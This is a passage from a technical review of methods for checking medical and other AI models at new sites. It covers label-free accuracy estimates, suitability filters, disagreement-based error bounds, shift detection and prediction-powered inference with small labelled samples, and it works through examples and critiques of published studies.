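With six models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/210, where D is the sum of the squared differences between estimated and true ranks. Swapping two neighbouring models gives D = 2 and a correlation of 0.943. So each estimated ranking had only one such swap, the smallest possible error, and the general model was always ranked last.

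Simply ranking the models by their AUC on source scans did nearly as well. For comparison, the correlations with ten groups per model were:

| Source | Small classifier: SUDO | Small classifier: source AUC | No training: SUDO | No training: source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| NIH | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

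SUDO was better in two of the six comparisons, worse in three and level in one. It had an advantage when few source scans were held back for checking. With 100 NIH scans, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUC. But Larrea and colleagues reduced only the held-back scans and kept the full training set, which for NIH is about 3,800 labelled scans. A developer with that many labels could easily set aside more than 100 of them.

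All three comparisons concern data from one hospital, so they vary the source but test the method at a single destination. Larrea and colleagues also removed scans from PadChest until its share of pneumonia cases matched the source's, which a hospital without labels couldn't do. They say the method doesn't require this step, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without it.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use. SUDO's score isn't on the scale of accuracy or AUC, so it can't reveal a drop that affects all the models equally.

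### Ranking models on synthetic scans

Synthetic scans offer another way to choose a model, because whoever generates them knows the right answers. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) tested five vision-language models, which take an image and answer questions about it. The questions were whether a lung CT slice shows a nodule, how large the nodule is, and which lobe of the lung it is in. They compared the models' ranking on 85,021 synthetic slices with the ranking on 26,085 real ones.

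Across seven real datasets pooled together, the average rank correlation was 0.98 for presence and size, and 0.80 for the lobe. Tushar and Rubin also held out each dataset in turn, removed the synthetic nodules derived from it, and checked whether the best model on the remaining synthetic scans was also the best on the held-out dataset. Seven datasets and four ways of marking the nodule give 28 comparisons per question. The same model was best on both in 26 comparisons for presence, 19 for size and none for the lobe.

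So the choice was wrong every time, even though the correlation in the pooled data was 0.80. To find out why, Tushar and Rubin examined pairs of synthetic scans included in the public dataset they used. Each pair showed the same nodule in two different patients. The models' accuracy depended mainly on the nodule when the question was about its presence or size, but more on the surrounding scan when the question was which lobe it was in. Differences between hospitals are more likely to affect accuracy on questions whose answers depend on the whole scan.

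In their results, the synthetic scans correctly identified the best model for detecting nodules on plain slices, but that model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on slices with and without a nodule) was only 65% on real slices, where guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 96% on slices with a box drawn around the nodule, but only slices with nodules had boxes, so a model could reach that figure by answering yes whenever a slice had a box.

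### Predicted and observed outcomes at each hospital

The most useful evidence would be a table showing each hospital's label-free estimate beside its true accuracy. Studies of health records don't seem to provide one, but some compare predictions with outcomes at each hospital, which tests the assumption behind AC.

*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) reports such a comparison for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The paper divides the number of deaths that occurred by the number the model predicted, so a ratio of 1 means the totals match. The ratio was 0.998 in cross-validation on the pooled patients, but it ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 at single hospitals left out of the training data.

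Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of death below 50%, and the average risk is 10%. It predicts that everyone will survive, and AC is 90%. At a hospital with a ratio of 1.43, 14.3% of patients die, so the accuracy is 85.7% and AC is 4.3 points too high. With a ratio of 0.56, the accuracy is 94.4% and AC is 4.4 points too low. Across the pooled hospitals, AC would be almost exactly right because the errors cancel.

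Chance accounts for some of the range. At a small hospital with 20 expected deaths, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.22 even when the model's risks are correct, so values near 0.56 and 1.43 would sometimes occur. At a hospital with 200 expected deaths, the standard deviation is 0.07, and such values would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

The model's ability to rank patients also varied. Its AUC was 0.854 in cross-validation and between 0.688 and 0.933 at the single hospitals.

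A more recent study gives detailed results for three Australian hospitals. Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, trained a system at the Royal Melbourne Hospital to recognise self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. A language model picks out possible cases and summarises the evidence, and a simple classifier makes the decision. Each row below is for one hospital:

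| Hospital | Notes with self-harm | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne (training hospital) | 1.37% | 0.985 | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Latrobe Regional | 1.68% | 0.990 | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Sunshine | 1.06% | 0.985 | 71.0% | 84.6% |

Precision here is the share of flagged notes that describe self-harm. Using Royal Melbourne's figure for Sunshine Hospital would have overestimated Sunshine's precision by 13 points, although the AUC is the same at both hospitals.

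Self-harm is rarer in Sunshine's notes, which lowers precision, but this label shift explains only part of the gap. If the system had kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, precision would have dropped to about 80%. The remaining 9 points come mainly from false alarms, which rose from about 0.22% to 0.37% of the notes without self-harm. Correcting only for class frequencies would therefore have left most of the error.

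Chen and colleagues also tested whether a calibration fitted at one hospital works at others. They fitted Platt scaling, an S-shaped curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities, to labelled notes from Royal Melbourne. The curve worked reasonably well at Latrobe but less well at Sunshine. They could see this difference only because they had labels from both hospitals. A classifier trained on Sunshine's own notes had a precision of 80.5%, but its sensitivity was lower, at 77.1%, so much of the change was in the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

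The system may have been right about some of the false alarms. Chen and colleagues read a sample of them and found that several from Sunshine described overdoses with stated suicidal intent, yet the annotators had marked them as negative. Part of the gap may therefore be a difference in labelling practice, which no label-free estimate can detect.

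## Can a site detect from unlabelled data that the model will fail there?

A hospital may only need to know whether the model is accurate enough there, or how inaccurate it could be, rather than its exact accuracy. If the hospital requires 80% accuracy, an estimate of 84% doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement, because it comes with no indication of how far off it might be. A yes-or-no decision can come with a limit on how often it is wrong, such as approving at most 5% of the models that should fail. An upper bound on error, such as "at most 30%, with 99% probability", gives the hospital a worst case to plan for.

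A 5% limit on wrong approvals applies to the share of unsuitable sites that are approved, so more than 5% of all approvals can be wrong. Suppose 100 hospitals test a model that is suitable for 20 of them, and the method approves half of the suitable hospitals and 5% of the unsuitable ones. It then approves ten hospitals correctly and four wrongly, so 29% of its approvals are wrong.

### The suitability filter

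The suitability filter that Pouget and colleagues propose produces a decision of this kind. It needs labelled source data that the developer didn't use for training, divided into two parts, and works as follows:

1. For each case, compute twelve signals from the model's output, including the highest confidence, the entropy, the largest raw score and the gap between the two largest scores.
2. On one part of the source data, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the model is right.
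3. Average the predicted probabilities of being right over the other part of the source data, and over the site's cases.
4. Test whether the site's average is lower than the source's by more than a margin m.

The null hypothesis here is that accuracy has fallen by more than m, whereas in most statistical tests it is that nothing has changed. The data therefore have to provide evidence that the model is acceptable. Without that evidence the filter returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model is failing or that the site supplied too few cases.

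Suppose the averages are 90% on 1,000 source cases and 88% on 1,000 site scans, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of 0.9. If the margin m is 5 points, the difference is 3 points inside it, which is more than three standard errors, so the model passes the filter. With only 50 site scans, the standard error would be 2.9 points and the same averages would be inconclusive.

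The filter resembles DoC, but uses the logistic regression instead of confidence and adds a significance test. It shares DoC's weakness, because the test accounts for chance variation in the two averages but not for a logistic regression that is too optimistic at the site.

### Tests on regions, years and cell types

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets, treating parts of each as sites. For FMoW, they divided held-out images from the training years by period and by region (Asia, Europe and the Americas). They divided images from 2013 to 2017 by year, by all five regions, and by year within the three larger regions. The smallest of these parts has 666 images. They divided RxRx1 by cell type. They divided CivilComments, which contains online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, by the group a comment mentions, such as women or Muslims.

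They set m = 0 and a significance level of 5%, and averaged over three trained models:

| Data | Folds | Correct decisions | Unsuitable cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, training years | 16 | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW, later years | 30 | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1, same batches | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| RxRx1, new batches | 8 | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| CivilComments | 16 | 93.3% | 0.2% |

False approvals stayed below 5% on average in every row. On FMoW, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, including in Africa, where accuracy was 51% in 2013–15 and 34% in 2016–17, compared with about 60% on the source. This result is more useful to someone using the model in Africa than any of the pooled errors reported for FMoW.

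The share of correct decisions is less impressive than it looks. In the later-year FMoW tests, unsuitable cases outnumber suitable ones by nearly three to one, so a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would be right almost 75% of the time. The RxRx1 tests are easy because accuracy ranges so widely across cell types, from 2% to 40% in the new batches.

The totals also overstate the number of independent tests. The FMoW results come from nearly 29,000 experiments, which reuse 46 overlapping folds and three models with different divisions of the source data. In the later years, a false approval rate of 1.8% amounts to about 85 experiments per model. Each fold supplies 210 experiments per model, so a single fold that was wrongly approved 40% of the time could account for all 85. A low average rate therefore doesn't show that the rate is low at every site.

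Using twelve signals was not clearly better than using one. On the later FMoW images, the largest raw score alone gave the same share of correct decisions as the full set, with false approvals of 0.8%. But a filter that used only the standard deviation of the raw scores approved 17% of the unsuitable cases in the training years and 81% in the later years.

### Calibration and the margin

Pouget and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the predicted probabilities are right on average both on the source and at the site. If they aren't, the margin has to change:

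m′ = m + Δ_source − Δ_site,

where Δ is the average predicted probability of being right minus the true accuracy. In the example above, suppose the source average of 90% is correct, but true accuracy at the site is 83% instead of 88%. Accuracy has fallen by 7 points, so approving the model with a margin of 5 was a mistake. The corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. The site's average is 2 points below the source's, so the filter no longer approves the model.

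The paper is inconsistent about the sign of Δ. It formally defines calibration error as the true accuracy minus the prediction, but the proof and the formula for the margin use the reverse. A developer who followed the definition would widen the margin at a site where the filter is too optimistic.

Calculating Δ_site requires labels from the site, so Pouget and colleagues suggest that developers periodically collect a small labelled sample from users. They didn't adjust the margin in their own experiments. On FMoW, the predicted accuracy at the site was often too high, and the overestimate grew as accuracy fell, but by less than the drop in accuracy.

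A margin of zero hides much of this problem. If the filter registers only half of any fall in accuracy, it measures an 8-point fall as 4 points. With m = 0, it still correctly withholds approval, because it has registered a fall. With m = 5, it would wrongly approve the model if the site supplied enough cases, as it would for any fall between 5 and 10 points. More data make this worse, because they reduce the test's uncertainty around the wrong figure. Pouget and colleagues found a raised rate of false approvals in an experiment with a 5-point margin and a logistic regression fitted on European images.

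Few hospitals would choose a margin of zero, because even with perfect calibration, a model whose accuracy is exactly the same as on the source would pass only 5% of the time. The published false approval rates therefore apply to a stricter rule than most sites would use.

### A bound from a critic that disagrees

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg look for a worst case instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and to disagree with it as often as possible at the site. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

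discrepancy = disagreement at the site − disagreement on the source.

If the critic's answers were the true labels, the discrepancy would be exactly the amount by which the model's error had risen. So if the critic found is at least as unfavourable to the model as the truth is, then with probability 1 − δ

site error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and site cases, and the last term allows for sampling error.

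Suppose the model's source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source cases and 17% of site scans. Adding the 15-point discrepancy to the source error gives 23%. With 2,000 cases each from the source and the site, and δ = 1%, the sampling term adds 7.6 points, so the hospital can conclude that accuracy is at least 69%. If the hospital had only 200 scans, the sampling term would be at least 10.7 points, however much source data there was.

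The critic is restricted to a linear classifier on the network's internal features or raw scores, because an unrestricted critic could agree with the model on every source case and disagree on every site case that looked at all different, making the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that networks' features are good enough for a simple rule to classify the new data well, so the true labels are unlikely to be worse for the model than the worst linear critic. They don't prove this assumption, and they note that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error.

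They tested the bound on eleven image datasets, including FMoW and Camelyon17. Coverage is the share of tests in which the true error was no higher than the figure given:

| Method | Coverage | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, internal features | 100% | 28.1 |
| Bound, raw scores | 98.9% | 15.0 |
| Bound, raw scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 |
| COT | 25.6% | 6.9 |
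| DoC | 16.7% | 10.5 |
| AC | 12.2% | 10.6 |

ATC had the smallest average error but overestimated accuracy in 70% of the tests. The bound on raw scores almost never overestimated accuracy, but it was typically about 15 points below the true value. A hospital that relied on this bound and required 80% accuracy would often reject a model that is right on 90% of its scans.

The table excludes models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which adjust a network so that source and site data look alike in its features. That similarity makes it harder for the critic to agree with the model on source data while disagreeing on site data, so the discrepancy shrinks whether or not accuracy has improved. For those models, coverage of the bound on raw scores fell to 75%. The bound on internal features still covered every case, with an average error of 19 points.

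The bound is pessimistic partly because some kinds of scan occur both in the source data and at the site. If one of these kinds is more common at the site, the critic can score higher by disagreeing with the model on every scan of that kind, even though the source labels show what those scans are. *ODD* (2025) describes a critic that accounts for this overlap and keeps its agreement with the model on the source data. The resulting bound is tighter, but it depends more on the source labels still being right at the site.

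### The 2025 correction

If the critic's training stops short of the largest possible discrepancy, the bound looks tighter than it should and may be false. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the earlier training losses can cause this when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data.

Training needs a smooth loss, because a count of disagreements doesn't show which small adjustments would increase disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss pushes the critic's raw score for the model's class below the *average* score of the other classes, but the critic disagrees if even one other class scores higher. The loss therefore makes disagreement look harder than it is.

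Suppose a model sorts skin lesions into ten classes, and one kind of lesion makes up 10% of source cases and 15% of cases at a clinic. If the critic disagrees with the model on all of these lesions, its disagreement rate rises by 15 points at the clinic and 10 points on the source, so the discrepancy rises by 5 points. But the critic's loss is lowest when it agrees with the model on them, which adds nothing to the discrepancy. With ten classes, this happens for any kind of case that is up to 1.8 times as common at the site as on the source. This one kind of lesion would make the resulting bound 5 points too low.

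Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the class the model predicts. It penalises agreement regardless of how the critic divides the remaining probability. Across 130 combinations of model and shift, the new loss produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80%. When they altered half of the site images to make the bound fail, the bound failed in every case.

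They also claim to prove that the new loss always leads to the largest discrepancy in the limit, but this doesn't seem to hold for more than two classes. In the lesion example, the combined loss is lowest at p = 0.4, however the critic divides the other 0.6 among the remaining classes. If it spreads that 0.6 evenly over the nine other classes, each gets less than 0.07, so the critic still predicts the model's class and the 5 points are lost again. Counting the critic as disagreeing wherever p is below one half, and using its next most likely class there, would fix this.

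For a two-class model, such as a tumour detector, the old and new losses are equivalent, so the correction changes nothing. For models with more than two classes, the correction improves the bound but doesn't make it fully reliable. With either loss, when the user set a small failure rate, the bound failed more often than that rate. The 130 combinations include domain-adversarial models, which may explain part of the excess failures.

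### Tests for harmful shift

Other methods raise an alarm when a site's data have changed in a way that seems likely to hurt the model. Detectron, the test proposed in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), also uses critics. It trains a few classifiers to agree with the model on its training data and disagree with it on a small sample from the site, then repeats this with fresh source samples of the same size. It raises an alarm if disagreement at the site is higher than in 95% of the source runs.

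Detectron needs very little data. With ten patches from the Camelyon17 test hospital, it raised an alarm in 97% of trials. On heart disease records from several hospitals, the version based on disagreement raised an alarm in 24% of trials with ten patients and 82% with fifty. A version based on entropy did so in 45% of trials with ten patients and 100% with fifty.

These figures don't show that the test can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Accuracy falls in all the datasets that Ginsberg and colleagues use, so detecting any change would count as a success. Their theorem, too, shows only that enough extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs.

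In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and tested it on records from later half-years. Performance hardly fell, and their detection method, D3M, raised fewer alarms than the tests they compared it with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance did fall and D3M raised the alarm.

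D3M randomly varies the model's last layer and measures how strongly the variants disagree with the original model, so the hospital doesn't need the training data. Nguyen and colleagues give a proof that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, but its condition can't be met. The rise would have to be at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability at the source and at the site. Disagreement is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance.

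The same detected change can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data. If more patients at a hospital have no recorded blood result, doctors may be ordering fewer tests, or a data connection may have broken. The inputs look the same in both cases, but the effect on the model can differ, and only the broken connection can be repaired.

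The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is working well. With 20 heart disease patients, D3M detected the change only 25% of the time, so a hospital where the model does worse would usually get no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues guarantee detection only for an idealised version of D3M with enough cases, and they define a harmful shift by disagreement instead of lost accuracy. Other guarantees mostly concern false alarms. The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level, however often the hospital checks. It trains a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and tracks the share of cases the second model flags. The guarantee requires that the second model flag cases the first handles well no more often than it did on the source data. In the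 paper's tests, the second model found between 40% and 90% of the large errors. An increase in errors that it can't recognise would cause no alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's error, and it limits the chance of an alarm when no such rise has occurred. The suitability filter instead assumes harm until the data indicate otherwise, which suits a hospital deciding whether to start using a model. Alarms are better suited to monitoring a model already in use, where frequent false alarms would lead staff to ignore them.

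### What one hospital would learn

| Method | Answer | Mistake it limits | What must hold at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability filter | "Suitable" or "inconclusive" | Approving a model that has lost more than m | Predicted accuracy is off by the same amount as on the source |
| Disagreement bound | Highest plausible error | A true error above the bound | The true labels are no worse for the model than the critic |
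| Detectron, D3M | Alarm or silence | An alarm when the inputs haven't changed | Identical inputs still have the same labels |
| Amoukou and colleagues' test | Alarm or silence, at any time | An alarm when large errors haven't become more common | Well-handled cases don't get flagged more often |

Even if the hospital can't check these conditions, an unfavourable result ("inconclusive", a high bound or an alarm) is a reason to have radiologists label some scans before relying on the model, much as a crooked agreement line is a reason to distrust ALine. It doesn't prove that the model will fail, because a new stain that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy could produce all three results. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that patients may get worse care if a test stops a hospital from using a helpful model.

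A favourable answer depends entirely on the last column. Suppose a hospital's slides look exactly like the source slides, but its pathologists use a stricter definition of tumour, so accuracy falls from 92% to 80%. With 10,000 cases from each place and a margin of 5 points, the suitability filter would almost certainly approve the model. No critic could disagree more often at the hospital than on the source, except by chance, so the bound on the error would be about 11%, when the actual error is 20%. Detectron would raise no alarm 95% of the time. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result applies to decisions and bounds as well as estimates.

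## How many local labels does a site need, and what do they add?

If a hospital labels a random sample of its own cases, it doesn't need to assume anything about how it differs from the source. The share of the sample that the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy there, whatever the scanner, stain or mix of patients. The only remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

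A small number of local labels can give a better estimate than a label-free method. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, ATC was off by 11.9 points on average and ALine-D by 5.5. For a model with a true accuracy near 75%, ten random labels would give an average error of about 11 points, and 40 would match ALine-D. On the pooled FMoW satellite images, ATC was off by only 1.5 points, and matching it would take nearly 700 labels. Staff at a new site don't know in advance whether their case is more like Camelyon17 or FMoW.

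### Chance and bias

For a true accuracy a and n random labels, the 95% margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n).

At an accuracy of 80% this gives:

| Labelled cases | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 200 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

More unlabelled cases also reduce chance error, but they don't reduce bias. Suppose a model's confidences at a hospital have a standard deviation of 0.2. The margin of error on their mean is 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 scans and 0.2 points with 50,000. If the model is overconfident by 7 points, AC is 7 points too high in both cases, and the larger sample only narrows the margin around the wrong figure.

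The formula assumes independent labels. If 200 camera-trap photographs come in bursts of ten, and the model gets each burst all right or all wrong, the margin is 17.5 points instead of 5.5. A site should therefore count bursts, patients or slides if those are what vary independently.

Measuring accuracy on a rare class also takes more labels. If 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, 100 random scans contain about ten cases. A measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 25 points, even though the margin on overall accuracy is under 8 points.

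### Prediction-powered inference

Labels can also correct a label-free estimate instead of replacing it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For accuracy, the hospital needs a predicted correctness q for every case, which can simply be the model's confidence. It then takes three steps:

1. Average q over all the unlabelled cases.
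2. On the labelled cases, average the gap between actual correctness z (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong) and q.
3. Add the two averages.

With N unlabelled and n labelled cases,

estimate = (1/N) · Σ qⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (zᵢ − qᵢ).

Suppose q averages 0.86 over 5,000 unlabelled scans. On 100 labelled scans it averages 0.85, but the model is right on only 78 of them. The estimate is 0.86 + (0.78 − 0.85) = 79%, whereas AC would be 86%. The same sum can be written as 0.78 + (0.86 − 0.85). The labelled scans look slightly harder than the unlabelled ones, so the estimate is one point higher than the 78% accuracy on the labelled scans.

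The margin depends mainly on how much the gap varies from case to case. If its standard deviation is 0.36, the margin is 1.96 × 0.36/√100 = 7.1 points, compared with 8.1 from the labels alone. Without the 5,000 predictions, the hospital would need about 32 more labels to get the same margin, so the benefit is useful but modest. The 7-point correction is uncertain by 7.1 points, so the hospital can't yet be sure that the model is overconfident.

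The correction removes the bias even if the predictions are poor, but it narrows the margin only if they are good. If q were 0.85 on every scan, the gap would vary as much as correctness itself, and the margin would be 8.1 points, the same as without the predictions. If q had a standard deviation of 0.2 but no relation to whether the model was right, the margin would widen to 9.0 points.

A weight λ on the predictions prevents this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the weighted form:

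estimate = (λ/N) · Σ qⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (zᵢ − λqᵢ).

The estimate uses only the labels when λ = 0 and is the version above when λ = 1. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if q is badly biased, and with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between q and z. In the example that correlation is about 0.5, so the variance falls by a quarter. Halving the margin would require a correlation of 0.87, which is far higher than is usual for confidence.

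The correction is worth making even when the predictions are very good. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the interval based on uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value.

A hospital can also calculate how many labels it needs before labelling starts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for this, which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions are uninformative. Suppose the hospital requires 80% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 85%. Under the classical formula, the hospital needs about 370 random labels for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the model meets the requirement. If the predictions cut the variance by a quarter, it needs about 280.

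### Several models and very few labels

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, get more out of a small sample by using several classifiers at once. If a few models score each patient for the risk of hospital admission, the patients who were admitted and those who weren't should form two clouds of points, with one axis per model. The unlabelled cases show the shape of the clouds, and the labels help to show which is which. Their method, SSME, has two steps:

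1. Fit a mixture model, which describes the scores as a blend of one distribution per class. Start with provisional labels based on the models' average scores, estimate each class's distribution, use it to update every unlabelled case's class probabilities, and repeat. Labelled cases keep their true class throughout.
2. Draw a label for each unlabelled case from its class probabilities, score every classifier against the drawn and true labels together, and average over many draws.

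If the mixture gives a patient a 70% chance of admission, a model that predicts admission counts as right for that patient in about 70% of the draws.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records, online comments, molecules and text. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, its accuracy estimates on the two-class tasks were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest alternative. Using the labels alone gave an error 5.6 times as large as SSME's. That ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100. Fitting the mixture to one classifier at a time gave worse estimates, so much of the gain comes from using several classifiers together.

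These results don't show how well SSME would work at a new hospital because, apart from a test on demographic subgroups, the data used to train the classifiers, fit SSME and evaluate it came from the same distribution. At a new hospital, the classifiers could all make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the hospital's normal patches have a dark stain that every classifier labels as tumour. A random sample of 20 normal patches would include no stained ones 36% of the time, and SSME's mixture model would then probably assign all the stained patches to the tumour class. Prediction-powered inference could miss them in the same sample, but its estimates would still be right on average over repeated samples, which SSME doesn't guarantee.

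### Choosing which cases to label

Random labelling spends much of its effort on cases the model almost certainly gets right. Suppose a model is confident on 70% of a hospital's scans and right on 95% of those, but right on only 45% of the others. Its accuracy is 80%. With 100 labels, the hospital could divide them in several ways:

| How the hospital picks 100 scans | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
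| At random from all scans | 7.8 |
| 70 confident, 30 others | 6.4 |
| 50 confident, 50 others | 5.9 |

The hospital still chooses at random within each group and weights the two accuracies by 0.7 and 0.3, so the estimate stays unbiased. The equal split follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of correctness within it.

The hospital has to guess those standard deviations beforehand, but a bad guess widens the margin only slightly here. If confidence didn't predict accuracy at this hospital, and the model were right on 80% of both groups, the equal split would have a margin of 8.4 points instead of 7.8.

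In this example, 100 well-placed labels are about as informative as 175 random ones. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) report gains of up to ten times on image datasets when they grouped cases by accurate predictions of the model's performance. For accuracy, a gain that large requires groups that almost separate right answers from wrong ones. I expect such groups to be rare at a new site, where predictions of the model's performance are in doubt.

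Gains for language models have been smaller. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by how much a smaller model's repeated answers differed in meaning. Across several benchmarks, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by an average of 22.9%.

A more aggressive approach chooses cases one at a time, giving those with a higher predicted loss a greater chance of being chosen, and then weights each result to correct for the uneven selection. A case with a tenth of the usual chance of selection counts about ten times as much, so one unexpected mistake on a case that seemed safe can distort the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that two versions of this approach did not beat random sampling.

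In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that active testing did worse than random sampling on two image datasets. They then added a prediction-powered correction, which used CLIP's predicted classes in place of labels on the unlabelled images. The combined method generally beat random sampling, although the two were level on one dataset when the predictions were given full weight. They estimated cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability given to the right class, so the gain may not be the same size for accuracy.

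Choosing between models can take fewer labels still. The method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) often needs fewer than 25 to find the best or nearly the best model. Finding that model doesn't establish that it is good enough. Even 25 random labels would leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on an accuracy of 80%, and the labels this method uses aren't a random sample.

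### A test on medical questions

A site may also want to know which individual answers it can accept without review. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied this for vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. The study used five models and three benchmarks: SLAKE (radiology), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (a mixture of clinical tasks). Its main target was an error of at most 20% among accepted answers.

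Without labels, a site can only pick a fixed confidence cutoff, such as accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this with two confidence estimators, BICR and InternalInspector, both trained on questions about everyday photographs. They tested 30 combinations of answering model, benchmark and estimator. In two of them, no answer reached 0.8. In 12 of the other 28, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. The highest error rate was 72.3%, though it comes from fewer than 50 accepted answers.

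The same cutoff could be safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another. With BICR, the answers accepted from InternVL3.5-14B were wrong 4.1% of the time on SLAKE, 21.4% on GMAI-MMBench and 34.6% on PATH-VQA. The error rate for Qwen3-VL-8B's accepted answers stayed below 20% in all six of its settings, but a site would have needed labels to know that.

With labels, the site can measure the error at different cutoffs for accepting answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 100 cutoffs, calculated an upper limit on the error at each, and kept the lowest cutoff whose limit was at most 20%. All 100 limits must hold at once with 95% probability, which makes a low limit hard to reach. Even if the model made no mistakes, it would take 39 accepted answers to bring the limit down to 20% and 168 to reach 5%.

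They compared two ways to spend the labels. A site can use all of them to set the cut, or use half to train a new confidence estimator on local questions and the other half to set the cut. The table gives the share of SLAKE answers that a site could accept with BICR, averaged over five random draws of the labels:

| Labelled questions | Qwen3-VL-8B, cut only | Qwen3-VL-8B, half for training | InternVL3.5-14B, cut only | InternVL3.5-14B, half for training |
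|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 29.5% | 0% | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% | 30.5% | 70.0% |

With 500 labels, a site could accept nearly half of one model's answers, but only if it used the labels in the right way, which was the opposite for the other model. For LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the least accurate of the five models on SLAKE, 1,000 labels gave no benefit. On PATH-VQA, which was harder, setting the cut alone never worked, even with 2,500 labels. At a target of 5%, nothing passed on any benchmark.

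Labels are easy to misuse by choosing a cut without allowing for chance. When the cut was the lowest at which no more than 20% of accepted answers in the labelled sample were wrong, the error rate among accepted answers to new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases across all budgets and models. When the cut was chosen using an upper limit on the error rate, this happened in 1 of 210 cases.

Miscounting the labels is nearly as bad. In an analysis that pooled the five models, counting each model's answer as a separate observation would have let a site accept 26.9% of SLAKE answers with the original BICR. Counting each question once reduced this share to 6.0%. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and counting each image once reduced the share to zero.

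These results come from benchmarks rather than hospitals, and a language model, not a clinician, graded the answers. The guarantee covers only future questions like the labelled ones, so a site has to label new examples after its scanner or case mix changes.

### What clinical bodies asked for in 2025 and 2026

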